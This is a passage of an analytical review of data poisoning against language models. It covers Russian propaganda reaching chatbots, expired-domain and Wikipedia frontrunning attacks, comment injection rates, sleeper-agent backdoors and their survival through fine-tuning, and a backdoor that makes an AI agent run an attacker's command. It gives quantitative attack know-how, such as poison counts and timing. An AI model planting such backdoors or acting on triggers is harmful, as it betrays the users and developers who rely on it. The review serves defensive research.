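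A page from the Pravda network can reach a chatbot through training or through web search, and press coverage often confuses the two. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered the finding, but the NewsGuard passage it quoted was about "retrieved data", meaning search results. An audit of a chatbot's answers cannot by itself show whether a claim came from training or from search.

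DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) provides the best evidence on the training route. It audits Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and about 40,000 English-language ones a year later. Even 40,000 articles would be only 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which contains roughly 2 billion items.

DFRLab, part of the Atlantic Council, also tested whether propaganda had reached the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could complete the rest. The test wasn't useful for Pravda, because the model's knowledge ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that Common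 Crawl had archived at least 17 times. The same test failed for a site from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so being in the archive is not enough to get text into a model.

DFRLab nonetheless expects that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the finding that 250 documents can be enough to poison one. This prediction goes further than the evidence. Souly and colleagues used those documents to plant backdoors, and the ordinary training text did not contradict what the model learned about the trigger, but Pravda's claims often compete with other coverage of the same events.

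The search route is easier to demonstrate. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes an April 2025 test in which four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts about Kremlin disinformation. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in response to narrow prompts on topics that reliable sources barely covered. The paper attributes the citations to these "data voids" rather than to grooming, but the two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. The citations are also weak evidence about training, because a model can repeat a claim it learned in training without linking to a source.

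GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found a much higher rate with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The fourteenfold increase doesn't measure how much worse chatbots have become, because GDI, which tracks disinformation, built every question around a data void and counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning as well as those that endorsed it. One of Claude's answers, about the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village, clearly drew on search, since it quoted a state-media report from July 2026 and added that no independent confirmation had turned up. But Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so a missing link doesn't prove that a claim came from training.

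The two routes call for different defences. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, removed the network's domains from their training data. For search, DFRLab suggests blocking the sites when the chatbot answers. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites, and the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The test was too small to show whether the answers agreed with the false claims less often. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) examined 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of those that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites also carried such material.

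### Does the stage reveal who the attacker could be?

One reason to classify attacks by stage is that it should narrow down the suspects. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Each training stage uses particular inputs: starting weights, data, code and, in some cases, a reward.
2. Only certain people can change each input.
3. To attack a stage, someone has to change at least one of its inputs.
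4. The defender knows at which stage the attacker acted.
5. The attacker must therefore be, or have help from, someone who could change an input to that stage.

The argument is valid, and it works well when few people supply the inputs. If a company buys all its preference data from one contractor, anyone who poisoned that data had access to the contractor's work, the transfer or the company's systems.

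It is much less useful for pre-training, where the suspects include almost anyone who can publish a web page. Details of the pipeline can shorten that list. DFRLab checked pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, and found that Common Crawl had saved them without their articles, because its crawler doesn't run the scripts that load the text. Those pages could hardly have poisoned a model trained on the archive, whatever their publishers intended.

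The second premise also leaves out a good deal of overlap in who can influence each stage. Members of the public can supply web pages for pre-training and, by talking to chatbots, prompts for fine-tuning. An employee who can alter the training code may be able to interfere with every stage.

The fourth premise is usually the weakest in an investigation. A defender normally sees a bad output first, and the same output could come from poisoned web text, a poisoned download or a page that the model has just read. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack back to the malicious training examples. This requires the training data, which companies often don't have for models they downloaded. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding in advance whom to guard against than for identifying the attacker afterwards.

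*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction of influence between data and models rather than by stage. Poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks fall into one class because in each, data changes what a model does. Extraction of training data belongs to another, in which the model reveals data. This scheme is worse than classification by stage for identifying attackers, since it puts the owner of a poisoned website in the same class as a user typing a jailbreak. But it draws attention to attacks that work together. Wang and Luan cite research in which poisoning made it easier to discover whether a particular record was in the training data. A defender who investigated only the queries that exposed the record would miss whoever had poisoned the data.

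## Poisoning pre-training data: how it gets in and how much is needed

Anyone can publish text on the web, but it poisons a model only if enough of it reaches a training corpus to change what the model learns. For years researchers mostly studied the effects of poisoned data and assumed that an attacker could insert it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an outsider to do so, one for datasets that consist of web addresses and one for Wikipedia.

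### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The maker of an image list such as LAION-5B looks at the pictures once, but users download them from the listed addresses months or years later. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, somebody else can take it over and serve different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the maker and later users see different pictures at the same address.

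"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found expired domains in all ten of the datasets it checked in 2022. In LAION-400M, a 2021 list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, the figure was 6.48%. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had lapsed by the day of its release.

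This kind of attack affects only people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To see whether anyone did, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message so that nobody received altered data. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model, using a private copy of LAION-400M. The attacker cannot change the captions in the list, so the team chose addresses whose captions already contained the word they wanted the model to associate with a picture. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, was enough to make a model similar to CLIP misclassify the chosen picture in 60% of cases. A related attack made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a harmless picture in about 90% of cases. Each test used only ten target pictures, so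 these percentages are rough.

Wikipedia presents a different obstacle because volunteers remove vandalism quickly, about half of it within five minutes. But developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps a bad edit even if somebody reverts it a minute later. In 2022 the snapshot software started on published dates and copied English articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. An outsider could therefore predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit it just before then. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

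Such an edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverts it before the copy is made. From 18 months of edit history, the team estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. This number is better understood as the success rate of one attempt per article, although the paper itself describes it as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, and people sometimes quote it that way. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, nobody could edit millions of articles in a day without running into rate limits and blocks. But an attacker targeting a few articles could try repeatedly. The team made no edits, so the estimate depends entirely on the logs.

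Of 35 other language editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, so the timing is more predictable. Datasets in those languages also often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. They found only one suspicious case, in which a domain speculator had replaced the pictures with advertisements.

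### Comments, advertisements and rewritten pages

Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, which an attacker does not control. Many of those sites let visitors post comments, though, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. The method, which they named HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

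$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

| Step | How the team measured it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | A scan of 181,857 pages that Common Crawl archived in late 2025 | 0.034 |
| The comment is still there after a program extracts the page's text | Test comments in place of real ones, in archived copies of pages | 0.719 |
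| The page passes the filters | The Dolma 3 filters, applied to those copies | 0.055 |

The product is about 0.13%. Most of the loss after posting happens at the filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages still left.

These filters judge a whole page, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Using GPT-4.1 to rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages that are more likely to pass than by rewriting the comments.

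Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl contains more documents than the Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl. The 3.4% also counts every page that shows comments, but in a larger scan only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those lowers the overall probability to about 0.03%. Some sites will also have spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved copy of the page. The team tested posting only on its own WordPress installations, not on real websites.

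Advertisements fail as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Scripts load the ads, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. Graf and colleagues found over a million ad slots in archived pages. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text ad.

They then reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run scripts. Most of the slots filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate embedded page, whose content the browser keeps apart from the surrounding text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, all of it either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. The study covered only ads that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a publisher adds to a site as ordinary text.

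Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see what this does to poison, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed the filters:

| Planted material | Pages | Still there after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| The preceding question, repeated after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
| The trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers | 300 | 6.7% |
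| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but without the trigger they can't create a backdoor. Rewriting therefore works well against poison that depends on exact strings but poorly against propaganda, which keeps its meaning when reworded. It also helps less if the developer trains on the original pages too.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

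In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published what were then the largest experiments on pre-training poisoning. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models with each number of documents, for a total of 72 models.

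Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 at every model size, well above the threshold of 50. The team did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere in that range.

The backdoor also developed at a similar pace in all the models. It appeared at about the same point in training, when small and large models had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. This pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

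For the backdoor that switches from English to German, Souly and colleagues saved money by continuing to train Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many points in its training. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. But packing many examples into the same batch made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and a batch provides only one step however many poisoned examples it contains. If so, poisoned documents work more efficiently when they end up scattered through a huge corpus, and the attacker doesn't have to plan this.

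In another test, copies of Pythia from early, halfway and almost at the end of training each received a few batches made up entirely of poison. Each copy learned the backdoor within about four batches, or about 4,000 examples, regardless of how much clean text it had already trained on. The number of examples needed depends on the behaviour and on how the examples are arranged, so it is not always 250.

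On eight standard tests of ordinary ability, a poisoned Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean one. (Souly and colleagues found a similar dependence on the count in fine-tuning, which has different attackers and a section of its own below.)

### From 250 documents to a number of web pages

The estimates for comments and for backdoors can be put together. If a backdoor needs 250 documents in the corpus, and each attempted page has a 0.13% chance of getting there, the attacker has to try

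$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages.}$$

If the estimate includes only pages that accept comments without an account, the probability is about 0.03% and the number of pages rises to roughly 830,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages.

These totals overstate the work involved, because they include pages without usable comment forms, which an attacker's program would skip. Only 3.4% of the 190,000 pages, or about 6,500, would receive a comment. The stricter count gives nearly the same number of comments, since it changes only how many pages the attacker must search. On Wikipedia, where many people watch for malicious edits, 250 successful edits at a success rate of 6.5% would take about 3,800 attempts.

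The two studies used different poison, which weakens the calculation. The test comments were ordinary questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The documents that planted the backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, which a moderator would probably delete and a quality filter might catch. The experiments with 250 documents do not show that 250 short comments, each surrounded by unrelated text, would have the same effect. The 190,000 figure is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate of the amount needed to get text into the corpus, not the amount needed to create a working backdoor.

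### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow. Their argument has three premises:

1. A backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the model and its corpus.
2. Developers train larger models on more text.
3. More text gives outsiders more places to plant a document.

Therefore, an attacker can more easily plant enough documents to backdoor a larger model.

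The experiments provide good evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant within the range tested, but current models are well outside that range. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest corpus in the experiments. That is more than 800 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 40 in the experiments. Nothing in the results suggests a sudden change at this scale, so the number may stay constant, but this is an extrapolation from the tested range.

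The behaviours were also very simple. Producing gibberish or changing language takes much less learning than finding a user's passwords and sending them somewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result therefore does not by itself prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) observes that earlier studies looked only at the text chatbots write, not at the actions AI agents take. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more data.

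Souly and colleagues chose simple backdoors because their effects can be measured in a model fresh from pre-training. Gibberish and German are easy to detect immediately. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is impossible to measure at that stage, because the model has not yet learned to refuse and may give harmful answers anyway. The drawback is that the headline results describe base models, whereas people mostly use fine-tuned models, and Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors did not survive fine-tuning.

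Whether a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text depends on where the extra text comes from. A planted page is more likely to be included if a developer doubles the corpus by accepting more pages from the open web, but the attacker gains nothing if the developer adds licensed books or synthetic mathematics problems. Stricter filters could make the attack harder as corpora grow, since they lower the 0.13% in the calculation above.

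Without that premise, the argument shows only that larger models are no harder to poison.

### General damage and the square law

General damage to a model, unlike a backdoor, grows gradually with the poison rate. Halder and colleagues measured this damage in models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using either gibberish or French translations of English text as the poison. They described the damage with a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poison rate, and found that the exponent *a* was not a whole number.

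This is surprising because a simple calculation gives an exponent of exactly 2. Take a model with a single parameter θ, and let θ = 0 be the value with the lowest loss on clean text. Near its lowest point a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so moving to θ raises the clean loss by ½*H*θ², where *H* measures how sharply the curve bends. On the poisoned text, the loss has some slope *g* at the same point. When a small share ε of the data is poisoned, training therefore minimises approximately

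$$\tfrac{1}{2}H\theta^2 + \varepsilon g\theta$$

The lowest point of this sum is at θ = −ε*g*/*H*. The clean loss there is higher than at its minimum by

$$\Delta L = \tfrac{1}{2}H\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{H}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{2H}\,\varepsilon^2$$

The parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate, but the clean loss hardly rises at first because the bottom of the parabola is nearly flat. With *H* = 2 and *g* = 1, a poison rate of 1% raises the loss by 0.000025, and doubling the rate to 2% quadruples the rise to 0.0001. For such small changes, the relative rise in perplexity almost equals the rise in loss, so it should also grow with the square of the poison rate. Halder and colleagues prove this square relationship for any number of parameters, provided that the loss functions are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum.

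Since the measured exponents are not 2, real training must break at least one of the assumptions. Halder and colleagues propose that the loss is almost flat in many directions. In those directions *H* is close to zero, so even a little poison can eventually move the parameters a long way, and training ends before they settle. Longer training lets the model learn more from the clean text, but it also gives the poison more influence. If the clean signal still to be learned shrinks with training time *T* as *T*^−β, and the influence of the poison grows as *T*^γ, then the damage at the point where the two effects balance has the exponent

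$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

For instance, if β is twice γ, *a* is 4/3. The team found many nearly flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters. But the explanation also assumes that training stops near the balancing point, which they did not measure.

The exponent matters when estimating damage at a low poison rate from measurements at a high one. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the damage 10,000-fold under the square law, but only about 460-fold with an exponent of 4/3. Small amounts of poison might therefore do more harm than a smooth model predicts, although Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold at very low rates.

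At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, which was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model, either exponent would imply almost no general damage. All the clean text in the corpus counteracts poison that has no trigger.

### Hashes, provenance and filtering

Split-view poisoning has a complete technical fix. The maker of a dataset can publish, beside each picture's address, a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one pixel changes. The download program can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program.

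Reviewers of the paper complained that the attack worked only on datasets without standard protection. The team replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked it, and that three more had been released without it since the paper's first version.

Checking images against their original hashes discards a lot of data, which may explain why people don't do it. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, and a strict hash check rejects these copies along with malicious ones. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design a malicious picture that still matches. Hash checking was optional for LAION-400M.

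One proposed defence is for Wikipedia's snapshot software to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for much longer. The team calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Another is for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Giving editors a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an attacker who edits a rarely visited article or makes an error too subtle for editors to spot.

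None of this protects the general web, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors whose corrections developers can wait for. A hash proves only that a page hasn't changed since somebody collected it, so a page that was already poisoned will pass. Developers therefore have to judge pages by where their text comes from and what it contains. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added comments. They did not test these measures. Removing all comments would discard much useful discussion, particularly on forums, where the posts are the main content.

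A filter that removes strange text should catch gibberish, but it may remove genuine writing before it removes fluent poison. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 genuine ones of similar length. The poisoned snippets had lower perplexity, so a filter that removed the least predictable text would have removed genuine snippets first. The poisoned snippets were meant for AI agents to read during a search, but a similar problem is likely in a training corpus because informal human writing can look less regular than text written by a model.

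Another approach is to look for what poisoned examples have in common, since they must all push the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for pictures and captions. It ranks examples by several features and uses the agreement between the rankings to decide which examples to remove and how many, without knowing the poison rate in advance. The method suppressed diverse attacks in tests of 19 attack configurations. However, it can remove good data from a corpus that contains no poison, and attackers who know how it works remain a problem.

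Even an imperfect filter means an attacker has to plant more documents to succeed. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. An attacker who knew about the filter could plant 625 documents to get 250 through, or 25,000 if the filter caught 99%. Developers can tolerate many false alarms, because losing one good page in a thousand hardly affects a corpus of billions of pages.

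### Protest campaigns

Some people want to poison training data as a protest, either against companies that collect their work without permission or against AI in general. Nepenthes, a free program from January 2025, traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, which it can fill with meaningless text. Its pseudonymous developer hoped to waste the companies' resources and to make their models worse. Poison Fountain, a campaign that started in January 2026, asks website owners to feed crawlers computer code with subtle mistakes in it, and its organisers say openly that they want to damage AI systems. (Artists have a counterpart for pictures, called Nightshade.)

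Site owners have some evidence that such traps catch crawlers, since they can see the requests in their server logs. But a request shows only that a crawler fetched a page. The page would still have to pass the developer's filters and then change the model. There seems to be no published measurement of either campaign's effect on a finished model.

Research on poisoning suggests that the effect is small so far. Quality filters are good at removing meaningless text, and developers can block a known trap by its address. Faulty code is harder to recognise, but the result about 250 documents gives its distributors little reason to expect success, because faulty code has no trigger and competes with all the correct code.

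General damage may depend on the share of bad data, in which case the campaign would need an enormous amount of it. Code made up about 7% of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training data, or roughly 400 billion tokens. To supply even 0.1% of that code, protesters would have to get about 400 million tokens past the filters, or nearly 250,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

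## Whether fine-tuning removes what was planted in pre-training

Planted behaviour is persistent if it survives later clean training. Persistence matters most to attackers who can only publish on the web, because they may get text into a pre-training corpus but cannot influence the fine-tuning that follows. If fine-tuning reliably removed planted behaviour, poisoned web pages would be a problem only for the few people who work with base models.

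Fine-tuning removes some planted behaviours but leaves others almost intact. Researchers have also found opposite effects of model size, so it is hard to predict what would happen in the largest models.

### What clean training does to a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in the loss directly penalises the planted behaviour. Each gradient step still changes weights that the behaviour depends on. Let *L*_clean be the loss on the fine-tuning data, and let *L*_bd be the loss on triggered prompts followed by the planted output, which is low when the backdoor is strong. After one small clean step of size λ, the backdoor loss is approximately

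$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) - \lambda\, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the backdoor stays as it was. If it is positive, the clean step strengthens the backdoor.

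What the fine-tuning examples teach therefore matters as much as how many there are. Examples of refusing harmful requests should work against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. They may have almost no effect on one that produces gibberish. (The same reasoning applies to backdoors that an attacker puts directly into finished weights, where Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that clean SFT cut success from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning mostly left the rest.)

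### Four planted behaviours in the same models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison language models during pre-training and then check which effects remained after fine-tuning. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. These documents looked like chat transcripts in the formats of five existing chatbots. The team excluded the format it later used for fine-tuning because an outside attacker wouldn't know it.

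The team then used SFT and DPO to train on ordinary helpfulness and safety data. They called an attack persistent if the finished model still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (denial of service) | Yes | Gibberish in response to up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
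| Answering harmful requests (jailbreak) | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the planted answer |

Although the jailbreak failed, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, while clean models responded normally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on a sample of only about 5% of the full corpus, may have been too weak to learn to answer a harmful request coherently. So it isn't clear how much of the failure came from safety training and how much from a backdoor that never worked well.

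They also tested lower poison rates, but only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. The other two persistent attacks may need higher rates.

### Fine-tuning aimed at the planted behaviour

Earlier in 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive safety training. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to insert security flaws into code, or to repeat a hostile sentence, when a trigger was present. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. SFT was the most effective safety method against them, especially in smaller models.

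*Sleeper Agents* is weaker evidence about web poisoning than people often assume. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the backdoors were added after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone with access only to the web could not do that. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a firmly planted backdoor, but it does not show whether scattered web pages can plant one that firmly.

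Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the English-to-German backdoor they had planted in Pythia during continued pre-training. They fine-tuned the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. This "simulated alignment" took only 250 gradient steps and cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions on 52,000 general examples.

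They also planted the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. About 100 such examples then brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, though not to zero. That backdoor may have been easier to remove than one planted in pre-training, because the service probably changed only a small number of weights.

The German questions were meant to stand in for harmful requests, and the English answers for refusals. The experiment therefore imitates safety training against a jailbreak backdoor fairly well, but it imitates fine-tuning against an unforeseen behaviour poorly, because the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was to write German and trained against exactly that. A developer could write such examples without knowing the trigger, but would have to suspect the behaviour. Souly and colleagues say that they did not test realistic fine-tuning.

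Clean pre-training without any such aim reduced the attack's success rate much more slowly. In one run, the team poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training and finished the original schedule on clean text. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took many times more training than the last. In other runs, the success rate started almost perfect but fell at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed with clean data.

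DPO has also affected backdoors very differently from case to case. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO on harmlessness data deactivated a backdoor that the researchers had planted during SFT to override refusals. DPO on similar data barely changed a backdoor that made an agent run a malicious command (described below).

These results suggest, as a working rule, that fine-tuning removes a planted behaviour when the fine-tuning examples are directly relevant to it. Safety data is relevant to jailbreaks but has little to do with gibberish, leaked prompts or terminal commands. The rule has exceptions, since small models can lose a planted preference for one car maker during fine-tuning unrelated to cars.

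### A planted preference that fades in larger models

Graf and colleagues, who made the estimate for web comments, also tested what such comments would do to a model. They pre-trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison consisted of short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then applied SFT with clean chat and safety examples.

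To measure the effect, they gave a model two answers that were identical except for the swapped company names and recorded which answer it considered more likely. A clean model chose the attacker's favourite in slightly more than half of the cases. The effect of the poison is the rise above the clean model of the same size, and dividing the rise after SFT by the rise before it gives the share that persisted:

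| Parameters | Rise before SFT | Rise after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All these figures are for a poison rate of 0.1%. The poison affected every base model about equally, but the larger models lost more of the effect in fine-tuning. The rise from 4% to 14% at the end probably means little, since there were three company pairs with only 20 test items each.

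The size trend also appeared when the team removed the labels that marked the poison as a conversation. At 1.3 billion parameters, the unlabelled poison had no effect after SFT, which is a problem for an attacker who wants the text to look like ordinary comments.

Part of the loss may come from a change in the test format. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in a new chat format. A model could still hold the preference but fail to apply it in the new format. The share kept therefore reflects both forgetting and a failure to transfer, and size could affect the two differently.

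### A planted action that grows stronger in larger models

The newest evidence is from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Xinyan Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which tests whether poisoned web text could make an AI agent run a malicious command on its user's machine. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used clean SFT, DPO and RLVR to turn each model into an agent that works by writing terminal commands. The planted command would download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

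The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string so rare in normal text that the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string, in this case any file path containing a certain company's name. It can turn up without the attacker's help, so an employee might set off the backdoor with a routine request.

The researchers gave the finished agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. They argue that this suits the threat, because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rate for a single try is much lower:

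| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every prompt were equally likely to set off the backdoor, a single-try rate of 1.8% would give at least one success in 32 tries about 44% of the time:

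$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$$

The measured figure was 10.5%, so a few prompts must have produced a disproportionate share of the successes. For most requests, the rare trigger had no effect, no matter how often the researchers tried it.

Each figure is an average of three training runs, which sometimes varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4 billion. Clean models never produced the command, and fine-tuned poisoned models produced it without the trigger in at most 0.06% of samples.

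The share-kept calculation does not work here because the attack became stronger during fine-tuning. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked on 30.2% of prompts after pre-training and 92.0% after SFT. The base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, and clean SFT taught it that format, which allowed it to act on the poison. DPO and RLVR then each changed the rate by only about one percentage point. A developer who tested the base model for this backdoor could easily underestimate it.

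Hu and colleagues describe this as evidence that developers cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove the effects of a poisoned corpus, which seems right for the behaviour they tested. But the attack took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 250, which were enough for a gibberish backdoor in base models, the success rate was zero at every model size. They tested no number in between for the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, so the minimum for the most dangerous version of the attack is still very uncertain. At the estimated inclusion rate of 0.13% for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a corpus.

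### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The figures in the table come from documents that state a rule. These documents look like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a record of a software change, and mention in passing that a certain command belongs with a certain kind of path. The researchers also tried demonstrations, which were chat transcripts where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command.

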